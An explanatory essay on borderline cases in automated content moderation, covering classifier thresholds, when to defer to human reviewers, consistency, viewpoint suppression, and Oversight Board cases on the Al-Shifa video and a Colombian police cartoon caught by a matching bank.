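# Borderline Cases in Automated Content Moderation: Human Review, Consistency and Viewpoint Suppression

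## How platforms decide what to remove, and what makes a case borderline

Content moderation is the enforcement of a platform's own rules about what its users may post. Facebook, YouTube, TikTok and similar services prohibit content such as threats, hate speech, nudity and praise of terrorist groups. When a post breaks a rule, the platform may delete it, show it to fewer people, cover it with a warning screen or suspend the account that posted it. Most of these rules are not laws, and a legal post can break them.

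Software makes most of the decisions. People post billions of items a day on Facebook and Instagram, according to Meta's *How technology detects violations*, and no workforce could read them all. In automated enforcement, software removes, restricts or suspends a post or account without a person deciding the individual case. Few people object to this for spam, or for a terrorist video that moderators have seen many times. The disputes are about borderline cases, meaning posts or accounts where the rule or the context leaves it unclear whether there is a violation, or where informed reviewers disagree. Many of these are political, because political speech is full of insult, sarcasm, quotation and pictures of violence. One long-running argument is over whether people should decide such cases. Another is over whether a rule applied to everybody in the same way can still remove one side of a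 dispute.

### From upload to appeal

In the second week of November 2023, an Instagram user posted a video from Gaza City, apparently filmed after a strike on or near Al-Shifa Hospital. It showed people, including children, lying injured or lifeless, and the caption blamed the "usurping occupation", meaning the Israeli army. The Oversight Board's ruling *Al-Shifa Hospital* describes how Meta's moderation system handled the post. The Board reviews contested decisions at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram.

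Meta's software checks new uploads in two main ways. One is to compare them with a matching bank, a store of files that someone has already judged to be violations. (Meta also keeps banks of files that should stay up.) If a new image is identical or very similar to a stored one, the software treats it the same way without a new review, so one mistaken entry can cause the same error across the platform. It is hard to decide how similar two images must be to count as a match. Meta (2022) gives the example of a misleading health headline, a screenshot of that headline, and a third image in which two changed words make the headline true. A person can easily see that the third image is harmless, but software strict enough to catch the screenshot may well delete the third image too.

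The other check is a classifier, a model that has learned from past decisions. It gives each post a confidence score, an estimate from 0 to 1 that the post breaks a particular rule. A separate system then uses the score to delete the post, reduce its reach or send it to a reviewer. The score above which that system acts by itself is called the threshold. A platform can also set a deferral band, a range of scores within which posts go to human reviewers. Sending a post to a reviewer in this way is called deferral. Some companies now put a large language model between the classifier and the reviewers. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) explains that these models are too slow and expensive to run on every post, so they typically handle the unclear cases that smaller models cannot.

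Meta ranks posts awaiting human review by the severity of the possible harm, how fast they are spreading and how likely they are to be violations. An ambiguous remark from a small account will tend to rank low on all three. Humans are also doing a shrinking share of the review. Meta said that AI was doing half of its content review tasks by June 2026 and that the company aimed to reach 90 percent by the end of the year, according to *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026).

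Platforms also find possible violations through user reports. Reviewers once spent most of their time on these reports, much of it on posts that plainly broke no rule, and software now closes many reports without a reviewer. For minor violations, though, reports have become more important. In January 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company would wait for a report before acting on such violations (quoted in Kayyali, 2025, *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation*).

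A classifier scored the Al-Shifa video as a violation of the rule on violent and graphic content, and software removed it without human review. Users normally receive a notice of removal and can appeal. Removals can also add strikes to an account, and automation can very quickly add enough of them to restrict or disable it. The user who posted the Al-Shifa video appealed, but software rejected the appeal, again without human review, because the classifiers had indicated "a high confidence level" that the video broke the rule. An appeal that relies on the score behind the original decision provides little independent review. Similar complaints have continued. *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) found that people who appeal a mistaken ban often encounter only more AI. Meta says in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) that people make the final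 decision on appeals over disabled accounts.

The user then turned to the Oversight Board, a panel of outside experts that picks contested cases from Meta's platforms and publishes its reasoning. Meta pays for the Board through an irrevocable trust and has committed money through 2028, as the Board's co-chair Carozza announced in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*. Under the bylaws of the Oversight Board (2025), Meta must carry out a decision on an individual post within seven days unless doing so could violate the law. It must respond publicly to the Board's policy recommendations within sixty days but does not have to adopt them.

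After the Board selected the case, people at Meta reviewed the video but could not conclusively tell whether it showed visible internal organs, which the rule prohibited outside medical settings. Meta described the post as on the "borderline", restored it behind a warning screen, and put a copy in a matching bank so that identical videos would stay up with the same warning. The Board agreed with the restoration but objected that Meta still kept the video out of recommendations.

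A case is borderline when informed people cannot tell whether it breaks the rules, even if the classifier's score is not near the middle of the range. People were unsure about this post, but the classifier scored it with high confidence, so a deferral band would not have sent it to human review.

### Two kinds of error

A wrongful removal is action against a post or account that did not break the rules. A missed violation is a post that breaks the rules and stays up. Precision and recall measure these errors. Precision is the share of removed posts that were violations, and recall is the share of all violations that the system removed. In the invented example below, a classifier scores 10,000 posts, of which 500 break the rule.

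| Threshold | Posts removed | Wrongful removals | Missed violations | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 300 | 15 | 215 | 95% | 57% |
| 0.7 | 480 | 80 | 100 | 83% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 750 | 275 | 25 | 63% | 95% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.7 catches 115 more violations but wrongly removes 65 more posts. Lowering it again to 0.5 catches only 75 more violations and wrongly removes another 195 posts. Every row uses the same classifier, so the platform can only choose its mix of errors. A better classifier could reduce both kinds at once. Of the 450 posts that score between 0.5 and 0.9, 190 are violations and 260 are not, so removing them all or leaving them all up would produce many errors. Whether people should review these posts depends on the harm each kind of error does and the cost of each review.

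Platforms raise and lower these thresholds, which changes what people can say in practice even when the written rules stay the same. After the Hamas attacks of October 7, 2023, Meta lowered its thresholds for material from Israel and Gaza, in all languages, and had not restored them by December 11. It accepted more wrongful removals in order to miss fewer violations during a surge of graphic posts. In January 2025, Zuckerberg promised that Meta's filters would need "much higher confidence" before removing anything.

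Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts precision at around 91 percent on Facebook and 92 percent on Instagram at the end of June 2026, which means about one action in eleven on Facebook was taken against content that broke no rule. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) gives a different measure for the third quarter of 2025: less than 0.1 percent of everything people posted was removed incorrectly. This figure is much lower because it counts mistakes as a share of all posts, nearly all of which Meta never considered removing. Even so, 0.1 percent of 100 billion posts would be 100 million. For missed violations, Meta publishes prevalence, an estimate of how much of what people view breaks a rule. The prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from 0.15–0.16 percent in late 2025 to 0.20–0.21 percent in the second quarter of 2026, which Meta attributes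 to real-world events.

Precision is also least reliable for borderline posts. To calculate it, people relabel a sample of the posts that Meta acted on. Meta's *Precision* explains that two people may label the same item, and a third breaks the tie if they disagree. This is sensible for an obvious threat, but when the first two disagree about a borderline post, one person's vote determines whether the removal counts as correct or mistaken.

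### Where the uncertainty comes from

Some cases are borderline because the rule is unclear or contradicts itself. When the Al-Shifa video was posted, Meta allowed imagery of a "violent death" behind a warning screen, but it did not clarify whether this included footage of the aftermath until November 29, 2023. The policy's stated rationale allowed graphic footage shared to condemn abuses, but its ban on visible internal organs had no such exception, and Meta instructs its reviewers to follow the letter of its bans. A careful reviewer could therefore have removed the video under the ban even though the rationale allowed it.

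In other cases the rule is clear enough but the context is missing. Satire, quotation and news reporting repeat language that the speaker may not endorse, and members of a targeted group may reclaim a slur by using it about themselves. The Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* describes a case in which a supporter of Alexei Navalny, the late Russian opposition leader, called another user a "cowardly bot". Meta removed the comment because "cowardly" was a negative claim about someone's character. The Board thought that a strict reading of the bullying rule might support the removal, but that Meta had ignored the wider context. Missing context also leads to missed violations. Meta's systems left up a Polish post that showed a curtain in the colors of the transgender flag with a line about curtains that hang themselves, which the Board read as advocating suicide.

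Many users say that moderation misses the context of their posts. In February 2024 Meta received more than seven million appeals against removals for hate speech, and eight in ten people who appealed used a new option to explain what they had meant. A third of those said that the post was a joke, and a fifth said that they were raising awareness. These figures don't show how often the software was wrong, because people who post real abuse also have a reason to call it a joke.

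Some posts stay disputed even after everyone has understood them. Suppose a platform prohibits abusive attacks on groups of people, and a candidate for office posts that doctors who perform abortions are murderers. One reviewer might see abuse of a profession, while another sees a statement of a moral position that millions of people hold. A more exact rule would end the reviewers' uncertainty, but to write one the platform would have to take a side. Milder disagreement is routine. Kath and colleagues, for example, cite a large dataset of mostly implicit abuse on which human labelers reached only moderate agreement about what was harmful.

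Weak language coverage creates a different kind of borderline case, in which the platform is uncertain about a post whose meaning is clear to people who speak the language. A pun about an Ethiopian minister may be obviously harmless to any Amharic speaker but unintelligible to a model trained mainly on English. Meta says that its newer systems cover the languages of 98 percent of people online, up from around 80 languages before, but a system can cover a language without understanding its jokes. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* that Meta employees told the Guardian in November 2026 that the systems struggle with nuance, particularly outside English.

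These problems have different remedies. Better drafting helps with a vague rule, showing the reviewer the whole thread helps with missing context, and hiring Amharic speakers helps with posts in Amharic. None of these helps much with the post about abortion, because a human reviewer can make a judgment about it but there is no right answer to find.

### Three meanings of consistency

Whether automated moderation is more consistent than human review, as its defenders often argue, depends on what consistency means. Suppose a town is divided over a dam. Opponents post the slogan "Bury the dam" and supporters post "Build the dam". The platform prohibits threats, and its software removes any post with a threat score above 0.8. Real threats often contain the word "bury", so the opponents' posts tend to score higher. The software applies the same threshold to both camps, but out of 1,000 harmless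 posts from each, it removes 60 by opponents and 5 by supporters.

This system has repeatability, because the same post gets the same decision each time, and even application, because the same rule and threshold apply to every speaker. It lacks an equal error burden, which would require similar rates of wrongful removal for both sides. It removes 6 percent of the opponents' harmless posts and 0.5 percent of the supporters'.

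The platform could raise the threshold to 0.9 for opponents of the dam. That might equalize the burden, but it would treat speakers differently because of their opinions. It could instead send the slogans to human reviewers. Some would approve "Bury the dam" and others wouldn't, so the burden might even out, but the same slogan would get different decisions. Retraining the classifier on the slogan would be better than either, but someone would first have to notice the problem.

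Meta mostly defends its record by saying that it applies its rules evenly. "Everyone on our platforms is subject to the same set of rules," it told the Guardian in November 2026, adding that in tests its newer systems made 13 percent fewer mistakes than humans on average. Both statements could be true, but an average error rate can fall while the burden on one side of a dispute grows.

### Suppression by intent, by rule and by effect

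Viewpoint suppression occurs when a platform removes or restricts lawful and permitted speech on one side of a dispute more than comparable speech on the other. Only comparable speech counts, so a side that posts more threats should lose more posts. Suppression by intent would be a manager who favors the dam ordering staff to take the slogan down. Suppression by rule would be a ban on "calls to destroy infrastructure", which only one side has any reason to make. Suppression by effect occurred in the example, where nobody meant to harm the opponents.

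These charges need different evidence. To establish intent, critics need internal documents or testimony. To challenge a rule's wording, they need only the published text. To establish effect, they need a count that includes wrongful removals on both sides, which outsiders can rarely obtain.

Public arguments tend to treat the three as one. In the autumn of 2026 Meta's platforms restricted the campaign of Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, the American protest coalition No Kings and a Senate candidate in Florida. Wallace (2026) reported in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway* that Meta blamed errors in its systems each time. Critics saw suppression, according to Combs (2026) in *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement*. If Meta's account is right, it did not intend to suppress any viewpoint, but its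 errors could still have had that effect. Three incidents aren't enough to prove that they did, because we would also need to know how often the same software wrongly restricted the other side.

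## The argument for sending uncertain cases to people

When software leaves it uncertain whether a post breaks a rule, a platform can remove the post, leave it up or pay a person to review it. Reviewers cost money and make mistakes of their own, so on some uncertain posts a platform would do less harm by letting the software decide. Machine learning researchers have worked out a rule for when to ask a person, and it shows how much the argument for human review depends on how good the reviewers are.

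### When a review is worth its cost

In 1970 the computer scientist C. K. Chow studied classifiers with a "reject option", which lets them leave an item unclassified. In this approach every rejection carries the same penalty, as Mozannar and Sontag (2020) explain in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*. If the penalty is 1 for a mistake and 0.1 for a rejection, the classifier should label an item only when the label has at least a 90 percent chance of being right.

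Chow's rule doesn't account for the errors of the person who decides the items the software passes on. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) proposes an alternative called learning to defer, in which the software considers the human's likely errors as well as its own. In the paper's example, a model is bad at detecting a rare, unpigmented kind of melanoma. If the doctor is even worse at detecting it, the model should make the diagnosis despite its uncertainty. The paper proves that Chow's rule is the special case in which the penalty for relying on the human is the same for every item.

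For moderation, let p be the probability that a post breaks the rule. Suppose that a wrongful removal costs 4, a missed violation costs 2, and each review costs 0.2 in wages and time. Suppose also that reviewers get 15 percent of posts wrong, whether or not the post is a violation. The numbers are invented, and only their ratios matter. The expected costs are:

- Removing the post: 4 × (1 − p), because removal is a mistake only if the post broke no rule.
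- Leaving it up: 2 × p, because that is a mistake only if the post did break the rule.
- Sending it to a reviewer: 0.2 + 0.15 × [4 × (1 − p) + 2 × p], which simplifies to 0.8 − 0.3p.

Without reviewers, the platform only has to compare the first two. They are equal when 2p = 4 − 4p, which gives p ≈ 0.67, so the software should remove posts above that value and leave up the rest.

With reviewers, the bottom of the deferral band is where leaving the post up has the same expected loss as reviewing it: 2p = 0.8 − 0.3p, so 2.3p = 0.8 and p is about 0.35. The top is where removing the post has the same expected loss as reviewing it: 4 − 4p = 0.8 − 0.3p, so 3.7p = 3.2 and p is about 0.86. A post at p = 0.6 is well inside the band, with an expected loss of 1.6 if removed, 1.2 if left up and 0.62 if reviewed.

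Worse reviewers shrink the band quickly.

| Reviewers' error rate | Expected cost of a review | Deferral band |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.8 − 0.3p | 0.35 to 0.86 |
| 30% | 1.4 − 0.6p | 0.54 to 0.76 |
| 42.5% | 1.9 − 0.85p | none |

When reviewers are wrong 42.5 percent of the time, the three options cost the same at p = 0.67, and a review is a worse choice than deciding without one at every other value of p. These reviewers still do better than a coin toss, but not by enough to justify the fee.

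The band also depends on the costs, which are value judgments. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (Yadav, 2026), a study by a Google researcher, uses the same three options but sets the cost of a missed violation at 5, a wrongful removal at 1 and a review at 0.5, with no allowance for human error. Under those costs the band runs from 0.1 to 0.5, so software would remove a comment at 0.6 without review, whereas in the example above the same comment goes to a person. People who disagree about which error is worse will therefore disagree about which posts need a reviewer, even if they agree on everything about the software.

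Mozannar and Sontag, who mention platform moderation as an application, train the classifier and the deferral rule together. They describe a case with two groups of items, where the expert judges the larger group perfectly. A simple classifier trained by itself tries to fit both groups and may classify neither well. It would do better to learn the smaller group and leave the larger one to the expert. For instance, a platform with excellent Amharic reviewers has little reason to train a weak classifier on Amharic puns. Later versions of the method choose among several experts, which better fits a company whose reviewers speak dozens of languages. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) traces this work.

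Madras and colleagues argue that if the human is biased against a group, a less biased model should defer to that person less often on the group's cases. In the town divided over a dam, if most reviewers support the dam, they could remove more of the opponents' slogans sent to them than the classifier would have. Madras and colleagues simulated decision-makers who were strongly biased or inconsistent, and found that deferral could still make the whole system more accurate, fairer or both. But their software learned from examples of the humans' decisions, so a platform copying the method would need a record of its reviewers' errors on each side of a dispute.

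### How many reviewers that takes

Suppose a platform makes 100 million decisions a day and 2 percent of them fall in the deferral band. That is 2 million reviews a day. If each person does 200 to 400 reviews a day, the platform needs 5,000 to 10,000 reviewers at work every day. If everyone has two days off a week, it needs a staff of 7,000 to 14,000.

A moderator who reviews 400 posts in an eight-hour shift without breaks has 72 seconds for each, and one who reviews 200 has 144 seconds. The legal scholar Tao Huang, drawing on earlier legal research, notes in *Content Moderation by LLM* (2024) that moderators sometimes have only seconds per post. Even 144 seconds is very little time to read a long thread, look up a slogan or watch a video twice. Having three people review each post separately takes three times the staff.

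A platform with too few reviewers has to choose which cases in the band to review. In the worked example, review saves the most at p = 0.67, where it costs 0.73 less than the best automatic decision, and saves nothing at the edges of the band. The platform should therefore start with cases near 0.67 and work outward. A shortage of reviewers narrows the band, as a higher fee does. Raising the fee from 0.2 to 0.6 narrows it from 0.35–0.86 to 0.52–0.76, even if the reviewers are just as good.

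All of this assumes that the posts in the band are the ones that need a person.

### Whether confidence scores find the contested posts

The deferral rule requires a true probability, and a classifier's confidence score may estimate it poorly. Yadav tested a cheap commercial model on 142,658 online comments from a public dataset that records what share of human raters called each comment toxic. Comments that the model scored at 0.97 had been called toxic by 49 percent of raters on average. A platform that removed everything above a raw score of 0.86 would remove many comments on which people were evenly split. Platforms can rescale scores to fit past human judgments. On ordinary traffic, rescaling cut the average gap from 0.33 to 0.13 between a comment's score and the share of raters who called it toxic.

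The model's confidence also did not help find the comments on which raters disagreed most. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, Yadav measured 0.46. Forty percent of raters thought a sarcastic comment calling women a "sub-species" was toxic, but the model scored it at 0.96. In the worked example, that score is far above the band, so no reviewer would see the comment. The Al-Shifa video had the same problem.

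Other classifiers did better. A simple one trained on the same comments reached 0.70. Google's Perspective, a specialist toxicity classifier, reached 0.75 on a smaller sample, though it had also seen these comments in training. Yadav also raised the cheap model's result from 0.46 to 0.75 by asking it six narrower questions, such as whether a comment was a threat or an insult, and counting the comment as contested when several answers were borderline. On hate speech from another platform, the same method reached only 0.52. So a score can help to find contested posts, but a platform has to check it against real human disagreement for each rule and each kind of post.

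Yadav's other main result, which is less intuitive, is that the cheap model's raw confidence was a better guide than the measure of disagreement to what people should review, if the goal is to cut costs. Under Yadav's costs, the software removes any comment whose probability is above 0.17. A comment that splits raters evenly is far above that threshold, and removing it has an expected cost of 0.5, the same as a review, so sending it to a person saves nothing. A platform that only minimizes these costs would let software remove comments in which half of all readers see nothing wrong. If it wants people to judge contested posts, it has to look for disagreement directly and accept that the reviews may not save enough to cover their cost.

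*When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions* (2026) proposes another signal, which is whether the software takes the same action on a post in plain English and on a version that mixes languages. If the actions differ, the post goes to a reviewer. This catches posts that the software handles erratically, many of which a bilingual person could settle at once. Another study showed 1,854 American adults pairs of posts and asked which was more likely to violate a policy like X's. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) compares the time they took with the amount of text that six reasoning models generated on the same pairs, and finds that people and models responded similarly to difficulty. That suggests a platform could treat unusually long reasoning as a sign of a hard post. But people may take a long time over a post and still agree about it.

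### How far reviewers agree

The worked example used the same 15 percent error rate for all posts. Real reviewers probably make few mistakes on clear posts and many on ambiguous ones, which are the posts that deferral sends them.

The largest body of evidence in these sources comes from Reddit, where volunteers and simple bots moderate each community. In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) studied 4.3 million moderation actions from 24 communities, mostly political or controversial ones that had chosen to publish their logs. About one case in seven was disputed, meaning that at least two moderators took opposite actions on the same item. This probably understates disagreement, because a removal that no second moderator checked counts as undisputed. However, communities about politics and conspiracy theories are likely to be more contentious than most of the internet.

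Nearly half of the disputed actions were in cases that involved a bot. When a bot acted first in a dispute, it removed the item 95 percent of the time, while human moderators who acted first approved it 69 percent of the time. Some of the bots' removals were mistakes that anyone reading the comment would notice, so a human reviewer is clearly worth paying for in those cases. For example, one filter enforced a ban on transgender topics by searching for the letters "tren", and it removed a comment containing the word "entrenched". These figures cover only disputed cases, so they don't show how often the bots were wrong overall.

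Disputes between human moderators are harder to judge. Trolling made up almost 10 percent of disputed cases and about 5 percent of undisputed ones. Harassment and brigading, in which a group from one community disrupts another, were also common subjects of dispute. In all these cases, moderators have to guess what the user intended. Alipour and colleagues found that moderators who reversed a colleague had served 51 days longer on average, and interpreted this as experts correcting less experienced peers. But 51 days is a small difference in a group where some people had been moderating since 2012, and senior moderators may also just get the last word.

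If a randomly chosen rater decides on the comment that 40 percent of raters called toxic, it has a 40 percent chance of removal. Two such raters would agree with each other only 52 percent of the time (0.4² + 0.6²). A majority vote of three would remove the comment 35 percent of the time, and two separate panels of three would reach the same verdict only 54 percent of the time. Software would give the comment the same decision every time. Human review of contested posts is therefore less repeatable than software, even with three reviewers.

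Human review may add little accuracy in return. If we treat the majority's view as the right answer, a single rater gets this comment wrong 40 percent of the time, close to the 42.5 percent at which the deferral band disappeared. For a comment that splits people evenly, the error rate is 50 percent and the review fee is wasted. The accuracy argument is strong when a reviewer has something the software lacks, such as the rest of the thread, knowledge of the language or common sense, but weak when informed people disagree.

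Trained reviewers with a detailed rulebook probably agree more often than members of the public do, but training, time and careful argument don't remove disagreement. Huang counts 43 free speech cases that the US Supreme Court decided in the twenty years to June 2024. Justices dissented in 26 of them, and seven were decided by five votes to four. The Court mostly takes difficult cases, but a reviewer who received only the deferral band would also see mostly difficult cases.

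Disagreement is also systematic. Earlier research that Yadav cites found that people's identities and beliefs shape what they label as toxic. Kath and colleagues describe an experiment in which people with a strong tendency to put themselves down marked significantly more messages as harmful. A review team recruited in one city and sharing one political outlook could therefore make quite consistent decisions that still favor one side.

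Dave Willner, who helped to write Facebook's early content rules and later led trust and safety at OpenAI, has argued that people are "bad at content moderation". In the talk, published by Tech Policy Press as a *Transcript*, he gives the example of breastfeeding photographs. People may agree that Facebook shouldn't remove them and still find it hard to sort large numbers of real pictures correctly. This is a good argument for using software where the values are settled and the work is mostly sorting, but it doesn't help with posts where the values are in dispute.

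Comparisons between models and people have the same problem. Yadav gave 14 leading models 56 comments and tested how well they ranked the comments that most raters had called toxic above the others. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, they scored from 0.84 to 0.91. The sample is tiny, and the comparison is with a majority of raters, so it doesn't show whether a model would beat a single reviewer. Alipour and colleagues gave six language models the community's rules and a comment, and asked whether moderators should approve or remove it. The best model scored 0.61 on undisputed human decisions and 0.51 on disputes between humans, where guessing would give about 0.5. Today's models are much better, but even they might not do well on the disputes, because the "correct" answer there was whatever the last moderator did. The same difficulty applies to Meta's claim that its newer systems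 err less than its reviewers.

### Following the machine, and the cost to reviewers

A reviewer who sees the software's suggestion may just accept it. Psychologists call this automation bias, and it can remove most of the benefit of a review without reducing what the review costs.

For the earlier post at p = 0.6, the software would suggest leaving it up, at an expected cost of 1.2. A reviewer who judges the post independently lowers the expected cost to 0.62. If reviewers accept the suggestion without thinking on half of such posts and judge the other half for themselves, the expected cost rises to 1.01. If they accept it without thinking on about three quarters, the review saves nothing. Outsiders can't easily know how often real reviewers do this, because the companies hold the data.

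Newer tools could make this better or worse. Kath and colleagues describe language models that summarize long threads for reviewers and draft the explanation of the decision. This saves a lot of reading, and a reviewer with 72 seconds may otherwise never see the start of the thread. But the reviewer then sees the case as the model has described it. One remedy is to hide the model's recommendation until the reviewer has decided, which protects the reviewer's independence but saves less time.

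The fee of 0.2 also doesn't account for the work's effect on moderators. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by American moderators who said the job had damaged their mental health. Alipour and colleagues point to research on burnout among Reddit's volunteer moderators, whom users often blame whatever they decide. The strain on moderators is an argument for automation, and it is most persuasive for clear cases of gore and child abuse, because people already agree on how to judge them.

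It is less clear whether automation helps the reviewers who remain. According to Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, humans in modern moderation mostly handle edge cases and appeals and label training data. This leaves them with fewer easy posts. Political insults may be less distressing than gore, but footage like the Al-Shifa video is both graphic and politically contested. A platform that gives its reviewers only hard cases should probably plan for 200 reviews a day or fewer.

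### Reasons, responsibility and better rules

If people are often no more accurate than software on contested posts, sending those posts to them needs another justification. Huang proposes legitimacy, meaning whether users have good grounds to accept a platform's power over what they say. He thinks research on moderation has concentrated too much on accuracy. Accuracy is the right aim for easy cases, along with speed and openness, but hard cases may have no agreed answer for a decision to match.

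Some of his hard cases turn on missing context. "William is such a Cheesehead" may be an affectionate remark about a fan of the Green Bay Packers, an American football team, but a Dutch reader could recognize a wartime slur. In others, two reasonable rules conflict. Facebook once removed the famous photograph of a naked girl fleeing a napalm attack in Vietnam under its ban on child nudity, then restored it because of its historical importance. Context might settle the Cheesehead remark, but the photograph required a choice between protecting children and showing what a war did to one. Huang argues that platforms owe users in such cases a proper explanation and a chance to take part, for example by commenting or appealing.

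Huang cites research in which users who received a reason for a removal were less likely to have posts removed later. This alone does not justify having people make the decisions, because a language model can also write reasons. Huang recommends using language models for this, as well as for separating hard cases from easy ones and gathering context for reviewers. But a generated explanation may not give the real reason for a removal. If a classifier removes a post because of its score and a language model then writes a paragraph about the hate speech policy, that explanation played no part in the decision. The problem largely remains when a rushed reviewer approves a drafted explanation.

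A second argument is that someone should be answerable for moderation decisions. Neumann and colleagues argue that users must be able to contest these decisions and that language models cannot take responsibility for what they produce, so the models should only assist people or supplement their deliberation. One could reply that the company is responsible either way. Users cannot question an anonymous contractor any more than they can question a classifier, and a contractor who must follow the letter of the rule cannot change the result. I think this reply is right about most of the human review that platforms now provide. It doesn't defeat the argument, but it means that a reviewer adds answerability only if they can hear the user's side, overturn the decision and report that the rule itself is at fault.

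The third argument is that rules improve when people struggle with hard cases. Neumann and colleagues point out that communities adjust their norms as moderators deliberate over edge cases. If software takes over, members lose the expertise they need to revise the rules. Software may also be slow to adapt to the revisions. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested models on chatbot conversations. GPT-5.5 identified exactly which rules a conversation had broken in 54.0 percent of cases, and in 35.3 percent once the rules had exceptions and conditions.

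Platforms can learn from hard cases without having a person decide every one. *Case as Judge* (2026) describes software that compares a new post with similar past cases, somewhat as a court looks to precedent. With such software, a small team could spend an hour on each of a few hundred representative disputes, write down its reasons and let the software apply them to the rest. That might improve the rules more than 2 million reviews at 72 seconds each. But the software can spread a bad precedent as easily as a good one, so the team would need to revisit its decisions.

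### What single decisions miss

Evelyn Douek, a legal scholar now at Stanford, doubts that reviewing individual posts deserves so much effort. Huang's later work builds on hers. Douek (2021) argues in *Governing Online Speech* that, since mistakes are inevitable at this scale, the useful questions are how many errors are reasonable and which kind a platform should prefer. Her example is Facebook's ban on advertisements for medical masks in March 2020. Automated enforcement obstructed volunteers who were sewing masks for hospitals, while some scammers' advertisements still got through. A reviewer could have restored one volunteer's advertisement, but to help all of them, Facebook had to change the ban or the way it enforced it.

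In *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (2022), Douek calls the usual remedy, adding more individual review after the fact, "accountability theatre". She wants regulators to look at the decisions a platform makes before any particular case arises, such as how it designs its rules and enforcement systems. Her objection applies directly to viewpoint suppression. In the dam example, a reviewer who sees one slogan at a time can correct that slogan but cannot tell that the errors fall mostly on one side.

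Kate Klonick, a law professor at St. John's University, thinks Douek exaggerates the contrast. In *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men* (2023), she replies that scholars had long described moderation as a system, and that individual decisions are essential parts of it. She also worries that dismissing those decisions could undo user protections that advocates fought hard to win.

Klonick's point matters in practice because a platform can only measure its errors if people examine individual posts. It therefore needs some human review to do what Douek asks, but it has to choose the posts differently. Reviewing only the deferral band will never reveal mistakes the software made with high confidence, like the one about the "sub-species" comment. To find those, a platform has to send people a random sample of posts from both sides of a dispute, including ones the software scored with high confidence.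 In the dam example, a sample with 1,000 harmless posts from each camp would expose the difference between 60 wrongful removals and 5. Five or six people reviewing 400 posts a day each could check that sample in about a day.

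## A Colombian cartoon and the bank that kept removing it

In September 2020, during protests over a police killing, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon as a comment on another user's post. It imitated the crest of the National Police. Three officers held batons over their heads and appeared to be kicking a person who lay bleeding on the ground beside a book and a pencil. The text included the words "Bolillo y Pata", which Meta translated as "Baton and Kick". In January 2022, Meta's software deleted the comment because the image matched one in a matching bank for criminal organizations. The comment had three views, and nobody had reported it.

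The cartoon broke no rule, but a human reviewer had added it to the bank by mistake, according to the Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022). The software then removed identical copies from the platform. When the user in the Board's case appealed, Meta upheld the removal but changed the reason from its policy on dangerous organizations to its policy on violence and incitement. Of the 215 users who appealed against removals of the image, 210 won. The user in the Board's case was apparently one of the five who lost.

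Despite those 210 reversals, the image stayed in the bank until the Board took up the case, about a month after Meta removed the comment. Meta then decided that the cartoon violated neither policy. It restored the remaining copies and canceled the strikes and account limits that had come with the removals.

The true number of removals is higher than 215, because many people never appeal. If one user in ten appealed, the software removed more than 2,000 copies. Meta gave the Board the actual figure but barred the Board from publishing it, arguing that it did not accurately reflect the quality of Meta's matching systems.

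### How a bank recognizes an image

The Center for Democracy & Technology (2022), an American advocacy group that commented on the case, inferred that the bank was not a tool for detecting new violations. The software therefore only measured how closely each picture resembled a stored one and never assessed whether the cartoon praised a criminal gang.

Meta converts each banked image into a string of data called a hash, which serves as its fingerprint. In one of the simplest methods, software shrinks the picture to an 8-by-8 grid of gray squares. It writes a 1 for each square brighter than the average and a 0 for each darker one, which gives a string of 64 digits. Commercial systems use longer and more sophisticated hashes, but the principle is similar.

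The software then counts the digits that differ between a new picture's fingerprint and a stored one. A blurry copy of the cartoon might differ in 3 of the 64 digits, while an unrelated picture would typically differ in about 32. If the platform sets a limit of 8 differing digits, the blurry copy counts as a match and the unrelated picture does not. A higher limit catches more cropped or edited copies, but also more pictures that merely look alike. An exact fingerprint, which changes completely when a single pixel changes, would almost never confuse two pictures, but anyone could defeat it by saving the image again.

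Each bank also has an instruction for what to do after a match. The software may delete the post, add a warning screen, leave the post alone or show guidance to a human reviewer. It compares some banks only with new uploads and others with old posts too, which is how it could reach a comment from 2020.

Because these steps involve no chance or judgment, the same file always produces the same fingerprint, distance and action until somebody changes the entry, the limit or the instruction. Matching also ignores everything outside the picture, including the caption, the account and the country, so a protester, a newspaper and a police officer complaining about the cartoon would all have lost their posts.

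### One error, many removals

The appeals allow an unusually direct comparison between the bank and human reviewers, because people reviewed the same picture repeatedly. The bank had removed all 215 posts, and reviewers rejected only 5 of the appeals, or about 2 percent. The reviewers were less consistent than the software but far more accurate. They may have had an advantage, since they knew from each appeal that somebody objected to the removal.

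The bank also applied its mistake to every account alike. But people who share a drawing of police officers beating someone are mostly critics of the police, so the wrongful removals fell mostly on them. For this image, the effect was to suppress their viewpoint. The ruling contains no evidence of intent, and a ban on praising criminal organizations does not single out critics of the police. To show that Meta's banks suppressed such critics more generally, we would need to know whether the banks also contained harmless pictures popular with the police's supporters.

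Meta required two reviewers to agree before an image entered a bank under its dangerous organizations policy. Yet Meta attributed the cartoon's entry to a human reviewer, and the ruling does not explain how the image passed the second check. Two-person approval reduces mistakes but does not eliminate them. If each reviewer wrongly flags one harmless image in twenty, independently of the other, both will flag the same image one time in 400, and about 250 of every 100,000 harmless images will enter the bank. A bloody parody of an official crest may well mislead both reviewers for the same reason, which would make the real error rate higher.

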